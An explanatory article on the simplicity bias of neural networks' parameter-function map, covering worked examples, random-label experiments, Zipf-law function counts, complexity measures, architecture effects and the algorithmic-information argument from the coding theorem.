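# Simplicity bias of the parameter-function map in neural networks

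## What is the parameter-function map, and what does it mean for it to favour simple functions?

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Each setting of the parameters determines the network's output for every input, and so defines one input-output function. The parameter-function map takes each setting to its function. Very many settings give the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. Randomly chosen parameters therefore produce some functions many orders of magnitude more often than others. The frequent functions are mostly simple, and this tendency is called the map's simplicity bias.

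Since 2018, researchers, many of them in the physicist Ard Louis's group at Oxford, have studied the bias as a possible explanation for why networks with far more parameters than training examples do well on examples they weren't trained on. The bias also bears on some AI safety arguments that predict what a trained system will do by counting the possible systems of each kind. A plain count gives every function the same weight, but random parameters are more likely to produce simple functions.

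### Parameters, training and functions

A neural network is made of units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a parameter called a weight, adds up the products, adds another parameter called the bias term (unrelated to simplicity bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice, the ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the outputs of the previous one as its inputs. A deep network has several layers between input and output.

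Random initialization sets all the parameters before training by drawing them at random, usually from a Gaussian or uniform distribution centred on zero. Training then adjusts the parameters to fit a training set, a list of inputs with their correct labels. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), repeatedly takes a small random batch of examples, computes a number (the loss) that measures how badly the network does on them, and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A network generalizes if it does about as well on the test set, a second list of labelled inputs kept out of training, as on the training set. Large networks often get every training example right, and these are called zero-error networks.

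Almost any change to a network's parameters changes its exact numerical output, so hardly any two settings compute the same function at that level of detail. Usually, though, only the final decision matters. The explainer *Deep Neural Networks are biased, at initialisation, towards simple functions*, by one of the researchers in this line of work, uses the example of sorting images of handwritten digits into odd and even. The network has one output, and a positive value means "even". On a fixed set of 100 images, the network's function is then a list of 100 bits, and a small change to the parameters usually leaves the list unchanged. There are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible lists.

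Much of the research uses Boolean functions, which take $n$ inputs that are each 0 or 1 and return 0 or 1. There are $2^n$ possible combinations of inputs, so a function's truth table can be written as a string of $2^n$ output bits, and there are $2^{2^n}$ different functions. With seven inputs, the table has 128 rows and there are about $3 \times 10^{38}$ functions.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, gave the map its name and its definition. If $\Theta$ is the set of allowed parameter settings and $\mathcal{F}$ the set of functions the network can express, then

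$$\mathcal{M}: \Theta \to \mathcal{F}, \qquad \theta \mapsto f_\theta$$

where $f_\theta$ is the function that the network computes with parameters $\theta$. Add a probability distribution $P_{par}(\theta)$ over parameters, and the map carries it over to functions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, write the result as an integral:

$$P(f) = \int \mathbb{1}[f_\theta = f]\, P_{par}(\theta)\, d\theta$$

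The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 where the network computes $f$ and 0 elsewhere, so the integral is the total probability of the parameter settings that give $f$. This $P(f)$ is the induced prior. It is a frequency, not a belief about which functions are plausible, and anyone can estimate it by initializing the network many times and counting how often it computes $f$. Geometrically, it is the volume of the region of parameter space where the network computes $f$, weighted by the parameter distribution.

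The natural baseline for $P(f)$ is the uniform distribution over functions, which gives each of the $10^{30}$ ways of labelling the 100 digit images a probability of $10^{-30}$, just as tossing a fair coin for each image would. The explainer reports a labelling with a $P(f)$ of about 0.05.

### What "simple" means

The standard theoretical measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, $K(f)$, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of $f$, here its truth table. A table that repeats 01 has a short program, such as "print 01 eight times", even if the table is long. The shortest program for a table with no pattern is about as long as one that contains the whole table.

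Almost all truth tables are patternless, because there are far fewer short programs than tables. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself. The University of Oxford's *Deep neural networks and Occam's razor*, a lay account by Louis, gives the general rule that the number of strings with complexity $K$ grows like $2^K$. So a function drawn uniformly at random from all functions is almost always about as complex as its truth table allows.

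No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for all strings, and its value depends on the programming language. Changing the language shifts $K$ by at most a constant, which hardly matters for long strings but can exceed the differences in $K$ between short ones. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that a suitable encoding can make nearly any single hypothesis short or long, so whether an individual function counts as simple depends on the encoding.

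In practice, researchers use a computable substitute, most often Lempel-Ziv (LZ) complexity, which comes from a method of data compression. It reads a string from left to right and cuts it into pieces, ending each piece as soon as it is no longer a copy of something earlier, so a repetitive string gives few pieces. Valle Pérez and colleagues count the pieces reading forwards and backwards, average the two counts, and multiply by $\log_2 n$, where $n$ is the string's length. A string of all 0s or all 1s scores $\log_2 n$.

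Take 16-bit strings, the truth tables of functions with four inputs:

- 0101010101010101 falls into three pieces in either direction (0, then 1, then one long copy), so it scores $4 \times 3 = 12$.
- 0001101001000101 falls into six (0, 001, 10, 100, 1000, 101), and so does its reversal, for a score of 24.

One 16-bit string scores 24, so these scores can rank strings but should not be read as program lengths. The ranking also depends on the order in which the inputs are listed. The regular string above is the function "copy the fourth input". "Copy the second input" is the same function with the inputs reordered, but its table, 0000111100001111, falls into four pieces and scores 16. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and say that there is nothing fundamental about LZ. They find that other measures, such as the size of the smallest Boolean expression for the function, also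 correlate with probability.

### A unit with three parameters

For one very small network the whole induced prior can be worked out exactly. Take a single threshold unit with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b > 0$ and 0 otherwise, and the three parameters are independent draws from a standard Gaussian. There are 16 Boolean functions of two inputs, so the uniform distribution gives each of them 6.25%. The unit gives them the shares in the third column below. (The last column belongs to a variant that comes up shortly.)

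| Functions | How many | Share of each, inputs coded 0 and 1 | Share of each, inputs coded −1 and +1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 0; always 1 | 2 | 27.7% | 10.8% |
| $x_1$; $x_2$; not $x_1$; not $x_2$ | 4 | 4.79% | 10.8% |
| OR; NOR | 2 | 4.17% | 4.39% |
| $x_1$ and not $x_2$; $x_2$ and not $x_1$; their negations | 4 | 3.55% | 4.39% |
| AND; NAND | 2 | 1.46% | 4.39% |
| XOR; its negation | 2 | 0 | 0 |

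A setting of the parameters is a point $(w_1, w_2, b)$ in three-dimensional space. Multiplying all three parameters by the same positive number changes no output, and all directions are equally likely under the Gaussian, so $P(f)$ is the share of the surface of a sphere centred at the origin on which the unit computes $f$. For each of the four possible inputs, a plane through the origin separates the parameters that give output 1 from those that give output 0. The planes are $b = 0$, $w_2 + b = 0$, $w_1 + b = 0$ and $w_1 + w_2 + b = 0$. They cut the sphere's surface into 14 regions, one for each function that the unit can compute.

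OR, for example, requires $b < 0$ (output 0 for the input 0,0), $w_1 + b > 0$ and $w_2 + b > 0$. The condition for the input 1,1 then follows. Three planes bound the region, so it is a triangle on the sphere. The plane $b = 0$ meets each of the other two at 45°, and those two meet each other at 120° inside the region. The area of a spherical triangle is the amount by which its angles exceed 180° in total, on a scale where the whole sphere is 720°. Here the angles add up to 210°, an excess of 30°, so OR's share of the sphere is 30/720, or 4.17%. The same method gives AND a triangle with angles of 120°, 35.26° and 35.26°, an excess of 10.53° and a share of 1.46%.

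No choice of weights and bias produces XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. XOR would require $b \le 0$ and both $w_1 + b$ and $w_2 + b$ to be positive. Adding the last two conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 + b > -b \ge 0$, so the output for the input 1,1 would be 1, but XOR outputs 0 for that input.

So the unit has a simplicity bias of a sort. The two constant functions together have more than half of the total probability, while XOR, which needs a longer formula than AND when formulas are built from AND, OR and NOT, has zero probability. But simplicity only loosely predicts probability. AND and OR are equally simple on any reasonable view, yet OR is nearly three times as likely because of the bias term $b$. For given positive weights, the unit computes OR when $b$ lies between minus the smaller weight and 0, and AND when $b$ lies between minus the sum of the weights and minus the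 larger one. Both intervals are as wide as the smaller weight, but the interval for AND is further from zero, where a Gaussian $b$ is less likely to fall.

The gap is therefore an effect of the parametrization, and other choices change it. If the inputs are coded as −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1, flipping the sign of $b$ turns AND into OR, so the two become equally likely, and the constants are no longer more likely than $x_1$ and $x_2$. If the inputs are 0 and 1 but $b$ is removed, OR has probability 25% and AND is impossible. If $b$ is kept and given a very large variance, the constant functions together have nearly all the probability. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, likewise observed that the probability of the always-0 function in a threshold unit with seven inputs approached one half as the variance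 of $b$ grew. Any statement about "the" induced prior therefore depends on the architecture, the distribution over its parameters and the way its inputs are coded.

The unit is also a poor model of a deep network because there are functions it cannot compute. No choice of parameters gives XOR, and with more inputs almost all functions are impossible. Mingard and colleagues note that a threshold unit with $n$ inputs can compute at most $2^{n^2}$ of the $2^{2^n}$ Boolean functions. For seven inputs, that is $2^{49}$ out of $2^{128}$. One hidden layer of $2^{n-1}$ ReLU units (64 for seven inputs) is enough to express all of them. In such a network, a complex function may have a tiny but nonzero probability, and the right training data can still single it out.

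### From prior to posterior

Suppose now that someone has a training set $S$ and keeps only the random networks that label all of it correctly. Bayes' rule gives the probabilities of the functions that remain. The likelihood $P(S|f)$, the probability of the observed labels if $f$ is the true function, is 1 when $f$ fits every example and 0 when it misses any. The marginal likelihood $P(S)$ is the sum of $P(f)$ over all functions that fit, which is also the probability that a random network fits the whole training set. The Bayesian posterior is then

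$$P_B(f|S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)} \quad \text{if } f \text{ fits } S, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Conditioning on the data removes the functions that do not fit it and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged, so any preference between two zero-error functions comes from the prior.

The threshold unit, with its inputs coded 0 and 1, shows how this affects predictions. Suppose the training set contains two examples, the input 0,0 with label 0 and the input 1,0 with label 1. Four of the 16 functions fit these examples: $x_1$, OR, "$x_1$ and not $x_2$", and XOR. Their prior probabilities add up to $P(S)$ = 12.5%, and dividing each by this sum gives posteriors of 38.3%, 33.3%, 28.4% and 0, respectively. For the unseen input 1,1, only $x_1$ and OR give label 1, so the posterior probability of that label is about 72%. With a uniform prior, each of the four functions would have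 a posterior of 25%, and the probability of label 1 would be 50%.

With a uniform prior over functions, the probability that an unseen input is labelled 1 stays at one half whatever the training data, because for every function that fits the data and labels that input 1, there is another that labels it 0 and agrees everywhere else. Mingard and colleagues tested this "unbiased learner" on Boolean functions with seven inputs, training on 64 of the 128 possible inputs. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit the training data, and a function picked uniformly from these did no better than chance on the other 64 inputs.

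A biased prior can also be wrong. If the true function is XOR, the threshold unit's 72% is worse than a coin toss, and averaged over all 16 possible targets, no prior does better than a coin toss. Sterkenburg and colleagues base their objection to simplicity-based explanations of generalization on this kind of dependence on the target. They argue that preferring simple functions is a substantive assumption about the data, and that calling it "Occam's razor" makes it look like a principle that needs no defence. The objection seems right within its scope. An explanation by simplicity bias needs a fact about networks and a fact about the labels people train them on, and the parameter-function map can supply only the first.

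In practice, people train large networks with SGD rather than by drawing random parameters until some fit the data. The optimiser probability $P_{SGD}(f|S)$ is the probability that training on $S$ with SGD from random initial parameters ends at $f$. The definitions don't make it equal to $P_B(f|S)$, and whether the two are close must be tested by experiment.

### The puzzle of random labels

The experiment that set off much of this work is in Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one. Nothing then connects the pictures to their labels, and the best anyone can hope for on the test set is 10%. They trained several image classifiers on the true labels and on the random ones, without changing the settings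 of SGD. These are the results with data augmentation and weight decay, two common safeguards against overfitting, switched off:

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
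| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

All four networks also reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels. Memorizing the random labels took longer, but only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, with about a million images and 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels, without any tuning for the task. Networks could also fit images made of pure noise.

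Classical learning theory explains good generalization by the limits of a model. If a class of functions is too inflexible to fit arbitrary labels, a good fit to the training set is evidence of a real pattern. These networks can fit arbitrary labels, so that explanation does not apply to them. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that if SGD only ever reached a small, well-behaved part of what the architecture can express, the networks should have failed to fit the random labels. The safeguards against overfitting do not account for the difference either, since switching both on raised the small Inception network's score on the true labels by only about three points, to 89.05%. A proof that SGD reliably drives the training loss to zero would not help much, because, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) observes, the optimization works just as well when there is nothing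 to learn.

We still have to explain why a network ends up with a function that works on new pictures, when an astronomical number of other functions fit the true training labels but fail on new pictures. Zhang and colleagues looked for an explanation in SGD, which in linear models always converges to a solution with small weights. Valle Pérez and colleagues looked for one in the parameter-function map. If the functions that generalize fill far more of parameter space than those that only memorize, a network that can fit every possible labelling can still usually end at a function that generalizes when it is trained on real data.

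## How was the bias measured, and which networks have it?

To test their explanation, Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network whose functions they could count. It is fully connected, with seven Boolean inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each and a single output, and it has 2,001 parameters. They checked that it can express almost all of the $2^{128}$ possible functions. Then they drew parameters at random, in samples of up to ten billion draws, and counted how often each function came up.

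Some functions appeared many times in the sample. If all functions were equally likely, a sample of that size would almost certainly contain no repeats.

### What the counts show

Sorted from most to least frequent, the functions follow Zipf's law, a pattern familiar from word frequencies, in which an item's probability is inversely proportional to its rank $r$:

$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r \ln N}, \qquad N = 2^{128}$$

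The constant follows from requiring the probabilities of all $N$ functions to add up to one, so it was not fitted to the data. The sum of $1/r$ over $N$ ranks is about $\ln N$, which is 88.7 for $N = 2^{128}$. The law therefore gives the most frequent function a probability of about 1.1% and the millionth most frequent about $1.1 \times 10^{-8}$, or about 110 appearances in ten billion draws. The measured frequencies are close to these predictions. They hardly changed when the parameters were drawn from a uniform instead of a Gaussian distribution, or when the variance was changed.

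Valle Pérez and colleagues took the match as a sign that the law holds over all ranks, which would put 39 orders of magnitude between the most and the least likely function. Most of that range is extrapolated, because ten billion draws can't resolve probabilities below about $10^{-10}$, so the counts cover at most ten orders of magnitude. If the law does hold throughout, we would expect to see only roughly the hundred million most likely functions at least once in such a sample. Together they have about a fifth of the total probability, and the rest belongs to functions too rare to measure individually.

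A later doctoral thesis from the same group, Mingard's *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), gives better evidence for the extrapolation. It looks at how random networks label just 20 inputs, which allows about a million possible functions, few enough for 100 million draws to cover. Zipf's law held almost to the last rank, where the probabilities dropped faster. With 100 inputs there are about $10^{30}$ functions and only the top ranks are visible, so Mingard uses the constant that multiplies $1/r$ in Zipf's law. If probability fell as $1/r^{1.1}$ all the way down, the constant would be about seven times larger than the $1/r$ law implies, and the data fit the smaller value. This is a good argument against a different exponent throughout, but a weaker one against a law that changes shape in the unseen ranks, because the constant fixes the tail's total probability but not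 how that probability is distributed.

Mingard also found Zipf's law in convolutional, residual, transformer and graph networks, and in a kernel method that isn't a neural network. The law describes how unequal the functions' probabilities are, so it doesn't by itself show a bias toward simplicity. It doesn't specify which functions are most probable, and their order differs between architectures. A prior can obey the law and still be useless for learning. Mingard gives the example of a prior in which all pairs of inputs are equally similar, so it contains no information about the inputs.

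Valle Pérez and colleagues linked the bias to simplicity with a second plot, which shows each function's probability against its LZ complexity, using 100 million draws. They left out functions that appeared only once, since such a function gets an estimated probability of $10^{-8}$ even if its true probability is far lower. All the functions with high probability had low complexity, and the highest probability at each complexity level fell roughly exponentially as complexity rose, in line with an upper bound from algorithmic information theory. The bound prevents complex functions from being frequent, but it allows a simple function to be rare.

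Depth made some difference. In samples of a million draws, networks with two hidden layers produced more complex functions than networks with none, probably because the smaller networks could not express them. Adding layers beyond two shifted the distribution back towards low complexity. Mingard, Rees and colleagues later repeated the count with ten-layer networks in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023). When they increased the size of the weights, the prior barely changed with ReLU units, but the bias weakened with tanh units (an S-shaped alternative to the ReLU).

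### From seven bits to photographs

Counting does not work for realistic inputs. A thousand photographs with two possible labels each have $2^{1000}$ labellings, and hardly any of them would appear twice in a feasible sample. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore used the Gaussian-process approximation to calculate a labelling's probability instead.

In a wide random network, the input to each unit is a sum of many independent random terms, so by the central limit theorem it is nearly Gaussian. In the limit of infinite width, the outputs for any fixed list of inputs $x_1, \dots, x_m$ jointly follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariances

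$$K_{ij} = k(x_i, x_j).$$

The function $k$, called the kernel, depends on the architecture and on the variances of the weights and bias terms. For many architectures, one can compute it without sampling any networks. The probability of a labelling is then the probability that all $m$ Gaussian outputs have the signs that the labelling specifies.

If the outputs for two inputs have correlation $\rho$, they have the same sign with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$. Two bit strings coded as −1s and +1s are uncorrelated if they differ in exactly half of their positions. In a wide ReLU network without bias terms, the outputs for two such strings have correlation 0.32 with one hidden layer and 0.49 with two. The strings therefore get the same label with probability 60% and 66%, respectively, compared with 50% for a uniformly random function.

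There is no simple formula for the probability of a set of signs with more than a few inputs, so Valle Pérez and colleagues approximated it with a standard numerical method called expectation propagation. They checked their approach on ten images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The frequencies of labellings among ten million random networks, with two hidden layers of 784 ReLU units, agreed very closely with those in samples from the Gaussian process. Expectation propagation was less accurate and seemed to overestimate the probabilities.

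They then tested a four-layer convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, on 1,000 random CIFAR-10 images. They drew 250 sets of parameters and calculated the probability of each resulting labelling. They measured complexity by the critical sample ratio, the fraction of the images that have another input with a different label within a fixed small distance. Labellings with lower ratios tended to have higher probabilities, and the correlation was strong.

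This result deserves less weight than the Boolean counts, because its probabilities were approximated rather than observed. On sets of 1,000 inputs, two ways of approximating them differed by up to about 10% in the logarithm, which is 30 orders of magnitude for a probability near $2^{-1000}$. An error common to all 250 labellings would not change their order, but some correlation between probability and critical sample ratio was to be expected anyway. A kernel that gives similar images strongly correlated outputs will assign high probability to labellings in which similar images share a label, and those are the labellings with a low critical sample ratio.

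### How many bits must flip

In *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018) measured simplicity by how many input bits one must flip to change the label. For wide ReLU networks with $n$ input bits, they used the Gaussian-process approximation to prove that the nearest string with the other label is on average at least $\sqrt{n/(2\pi \ln n)}$ flips away when $n$ is large. If one flips bits in random order instead, the average number of flips needed to change the label grows in proportion to $n$, and in simulations it was about $n/3$.

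For a uniformly random function, the two averages are one and two flips, regardless of input length. For a random network with 784 input bits, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, they are about 4.3 and 260 flips.

A rough argument starts by scaling the output so that its variance is 1. Flipping one bit of the input then changes the output by a random amount with a variance of at most about $4/n$. If successive changes were independent, the total change after $h$ flips would have variance $4h/n$, which reaches 1 at $h = n/4$, and around that point the output is likely to change sign. Choosing the most effective bit each time reduces the number of flips needed to order $\sqrt{n/\ln n}$. This is because the largest of $n$ random changes is about $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ times as large as a typical one, and the changes now all push the output in the same direction instead of partly cancelling.

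In simulations with two hidden layers, the formula for the nearest string worked well for inputs of about 100 bits or more. Both growth rates also hold for activation functions (the units' nonlinear functions) other than the ReLU. With some of them, though, the distances can shrink exponentially as the network gets deeper, as happens with tanh for some choices of the weight and bias variances.

De Palma and colleagues also point out that a function can have low Kolmogorov complexity and still be very unlikely. The parity function outputs whether the number of 1s in the input is odd. A very short program computes it, but flipping any single bit changes its output, so its probability in these random networks is exponentially small in $n$.

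### Transformers and recurrent networks

Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, extended the question to networks that process sequences. They measured sensitivity, the probability that flipping one randomly chosen bit of a random input changes the output. It is 0 for a constant function, 1 for parity and about one half for a function drawn uniformly at random. They compared untrained transformers, the architecture behind current language models, with untrained recurrent networks (mostly LSTMs), which read a sequence one item at a time and update an internal memory.

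With weights drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, the transformers were heavily concentrated at very low sensitivity. The LSTMs had higher values, though still below one half. Even 12-layer transformers were more concentrated at low sensitivity than one-layer LSTMs. But practitioners don't start training from weights that large. With a standard initialization, both architectures had low sensitivity, and the transformers had only somewhat lower values than the LSTMs.

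Among ten million random LSTMs with five-bit inputs, about one in 30,000 computed parity, over 60,000 times the rate for uniformly drawn functions. None of ten million random transformers did, so transformers lack the LSTMs' large excess of parity functions. This result doesn't show that parity is rarer in transformers than under the uniform distribution, because ten million uniform draws would probably contain no parity function either.

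The LSTM's excess makes sense because a network that reads one bit at a time can compute parity by storing a single bit, which records whether the number of 1s so far is odd. A fully connected network has no such memory, so whether parity counts as simple depends partly on the architecture.

### The activation function

Most of this evidence came from networks built from ReLUs or similar parts. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) tested how much the bias depends on that choice. They evaluated fully connected networks with random weights on a grid of points in a square, which turns each network's function into a greyscale picture. They measured each picture's complexity mainly by its average frequency when written as a sum of waves (its Fourier decomposition).

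ReLU networks gave smooth, low-frequency pictures at every depth and weight size, with almost no variation between draws. GELU and other smooth relatives of the ReLU behaved similarly, though complexity rose slightly with larger weights and greater depth. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, complexity rose steeply with both weight size and depth. One reason is that multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Scaling up the weights, with the bias terms scaled to match, therefore makes the function's outputs larger without adding detail. A tanh curve is nearly straight around zero and flat further out, so larger weights turn gentle slopes into steps.

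Other parts of the architecture matter too:

- Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low for every activation function at any depth.
- Layer normalization, which rescales the values inside a layer to a standard mean and spread, removed the effect of weight size.
- Multiplying internal signals together, as transformers do in their attention layers, raised complexity.
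- Width made no difference.

Teney and colleagues also built a network whose random parameters give all frequencies equal weight. Its functions looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train the network, but it was practically useless.

The same effects appeared in an untrained GPT-2, a language model from 2019. With random weights, it produced fairly repetitive sequences of 100 tokens. Replacing its activation function with tanh or sine made the sequences more complex, and replacing it with ReLU made them simpler.

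This work narrowed the 2018 claim. Valle Pérez and colleagues had expected the bias in many kinds of deep network, based on a general argument about input-output maps and experiments with ReLUs. According to Teney and colleagues, random weights produce functions with a typical complexity that depends on the architecture and need not be low. It is low in popular designs, and they suggest that researchers settled on them because those designs worked well on real data. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) also makes the narrower claim, attributing the skew towards simple functions to common ways of building and initializing networks, not to neural networks in general.

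### When another preference works better

If the architecture determines the typical complexity of a network's functions, low complexity should sometimes be the wrong choice. In a 2025 conference paper, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues looked for such cases by learning the activation function. They represented it as about 50 adjustable points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a small fully connected network with the activation function fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the activation function to improve accuracy on held-out data.

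On four standard image-classification datasets, learned activation functions were hardly better than the ReLU, and a search that started from the ReLU ended close to the GELU. When networks predicted a digit's value as a number instead of choosing among ten classes, learned activations did clearly better, and the trained networks computed more complex functions. On 16 tabular datasets, a kind of data on which ordinary networks often perform worse than decision trees, networks with learned activations matched the trees.

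Another test used images that combined an MNIST digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph, both of which predicted the label during training. ReLU networks relied on the digit alone and performed at chance when only the photograph predicted the label. A network with an activation function learned for this task relied more on the photograph. The last group of tasks came from research on grokking, in which a network memorizes its training set and starts to generalize only much later. On addition modulo 27, a learned activation function made the network converge about ten times faster and nearly eliminated the delay between memorization and generalization.

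The networks were small, and the search optimized accuracy, not complexity, so higher complexity may not explain all of the gain. On one image dataset, networks of equal complexity but with different activation functions differed in accuracy. Still, the results suggest that a simplicity bias is not an advantage on every task.

### Where the complexity measures disagree

The studies above used several measures of complexity. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared five of them on the functions from their Boolean experiment and found that all were correlated with one another, but the measures can give conflicting results for particular functions. The table gives approximate values for four functions of seven inputs. The entropy of the labels depends only on the share of 1s in the truth table. The Boolean expression is the smallest one made by joining AND-terms with OR. On Boolean inputs, the critical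 sample ratio is the fraction of inputs for which flipping a single bit can change the output.

| Measure | Always 0 | Copy the last input | Parity | Typical random function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LZ complexity | 7 | 21 | 91 | about 150 |
| Boolean expression | constant | one variable | 64 terms of 7 variables | fewer than 64 terms |
| Entropy of the labels | 0 | 1 | 1 | close to 1 |
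| Sensitivity | 0 | 0.14 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Critical sample ratio | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |

Entropy is the crudest of these measures, since a function that copies one input bit has the same entropy as parity. Valle Pérez and colleagues trained networks on target functions that all had maximum entropy and found that errors still rose with LZ complexity, so entropy misses something that matters for learning. The critical sample ratio also fails to distinguish copying from parity, because flipping the copied bit changes the output for every input. Sensitivity does distinguish them. Bhattamishra and colleagues note that high sensitivity implies high entropy and a high critical sample ratio, but a function can have both without high sensitivity.

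The complexity measures disagree most about parity. It is the most complex function by sensitivity and by the length of its Boolean expression, more complex than a random function. But its LZ complexity is well below that of a random function, and its Kolmogorov complexity is very low. For wide ReLU networks, sensitivity is the better guide to parity's probability, as De Palma and colleagues' theorem implies. LZ complexity can also be too high. Some functions with the maximum LZ score are not random, and Valle Pérez and colleagues found that networks generalized better on these functions than on truly random ones.

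For inputs that vary continuously, researchers mostly measure how much the output fluctuates. One such measure is the Fourier measure in *Neural Redshift*, which agreed closely there with LZ complexity and with a version that uses polynomials instead of waves. For Boolean functions, average sensitivity is a kind of average frequency, so these measures rank parity the same way sensitivity does. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) also uses frequency, because many earlier measures needed carefully controlled datasets. The 2025 study of learned activations used total variation, the total amount by which the output rises and falls along a straight line between two training examples.

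Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, also work along lines between data points. They fit the output along each line with a sum of Chebyshev polynomials, a standard family of polynomials of increasing degree $k$, and define the effective degree from the fitted coefficients $c_k$:

$$ED = \sum_k |c_k|\, k$$

Effective degree is averaged over many random pairs of data points. A straight-line output uses only degrees 0 and 1, and extra bends add higher degrees. Doubling the output doubles the measure without changing any decision, so a second version divides it by $\sum_k |c_k|$. Among image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with different settings, effective degree tracked the gap between training and test accuracy better than measures based on the size of the parameters or the sharpness of the loss. This result is about trained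 networks and isn't evidence about the induced prior. Since the measure covers only the lines between data points, a function that varies wildly elsewhere can still count as simple.

There is no generally accepted measure of simplicity. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) treats the bias at initialization as established but takes no measure as definitive. The choice of measure hardly matters when comparing nearly constant functions with patternless ones, but it does matter for functions like parity, which have a short description but whose output changes whenever a single input bit is flipped. For these functions, the right measure differs between a ReLU network and an LSTM.

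## Why would random parameters favour simple functions?

Sampling shows that random parameters favour simple functions in many common architectures, but it doesn't explain why. Algorithmic information theory, the mathematics of program length, gave Valle Pérez and colleagues a general reason to expect the bias, one that has little to do with neural networks.

### Random programs

Imagine a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program, and let coin tosses supply the bits of its program. The machine uses a code in which no program is the beginning of another, so each program of $l$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-l}$. Let $P(x)$ be the probability that the machine outputs the string $x$. The shortest program for $x$ has $K(x)$ bits, so $P(x)$ is at least $2^{-K(x)}$. Longer programs can output $x$ too, and it isn't obvious how much they add. Leonid Levin proved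 in 1974 that they add at most a constant factor:

$$2^{-K(x)} \le P(x) \le 2^{-K(x)+O(1)}$$

This is the coding theorem, and its $O(1)$ term depends on the machine but not on $x$. If one string's shortest program is 20 bits shorter than another's, the first string is about a million times as likely, up to a constant factor.

A neural network is not a universal machine, and nobody can compute $K$ for all strings. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a weaker result for maps whose outputs a computer can always calculate. Let $f$ be such a map, let $n$ measure the size of its set of inputs, and let $P(x)$ be the probability that a random input gives the output $x$.

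1. A program that already has $f$ and $n$ can run $f$ on every input and tabulate $P(x)$ for every output.
2. From the table, it can assign each output a binary codeword of about $1 - \log_2 P(x)$ bits, so that frequent outputs get short codewords. An output with probability 1/8 gets 4 bits.
3. The codeword for $x$, plus fixed instructions for the first two steps, is a program for $x$. So the length of the shortest program for $x$, given $f$ and $n$, is at most $-\log_2 P(x) + O(1)$.

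Writing $K(x|f,n)$ for that length and rearranging gives

$$P(x) \le 2^{-K(x|f,n)+O(1)}.$$

Anyone who has the map can describe a frequent output briefly by its codeword, so an output with no brief description cannot be frequent.

This bound still depends on the map. But a program for $x$ can also include descriptions of $f$ and $n$, so $K(x)$ exceeds $K(x|f,n)$ by at most $K(f) + K(n) + O(1)$. If the map is much simpler than the output, the difference hardly matters. Dingle and colleagues then replace $K$ with a computable measure $\tilde K$, such as LZ complexity, and put the unknown constants into two numbers, $a$ and $b$, which depend on the map but not on $x$:

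$$P(x) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde K(x)+b}$$

Besides a simple map, the bound requires many more inputs than outputs, a large number of outputs, and a nonlinear map. The map also shouldn't produce many strings like the digits of π, which a short program can generate but a compression method can't shorten. The step from $K$ to $\tilde K$ is a conjecture supported by experiments. The bound worked well for RNA folding and for models of daily biological rhythms, financial trading and plant growth. More than half of RNA sequences of 55 letters fold into fewer than 0.1% of the possible structures.

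In the parameter-function map, the inputs are parameter settings and the outputs are truth tables. Dingle and colleagues estimate $a$ as $\log_2$ of the number of outputs divided by the largest complexity, and set $b = 0$ by default. With seven Boolean inputs there are $2^{128}$ functions, and a typical random one has an LZ complexity of about 150, so $a$ is about 0.85. The bound is then about 1.6% for the always-0 function, $4 \times 10^{-6}$ for copying the last input, and $4 \times 10^{-24}$ for parity. The 1.6% is close to the 1.1% that Zipf's law predicts for the most frequent function.

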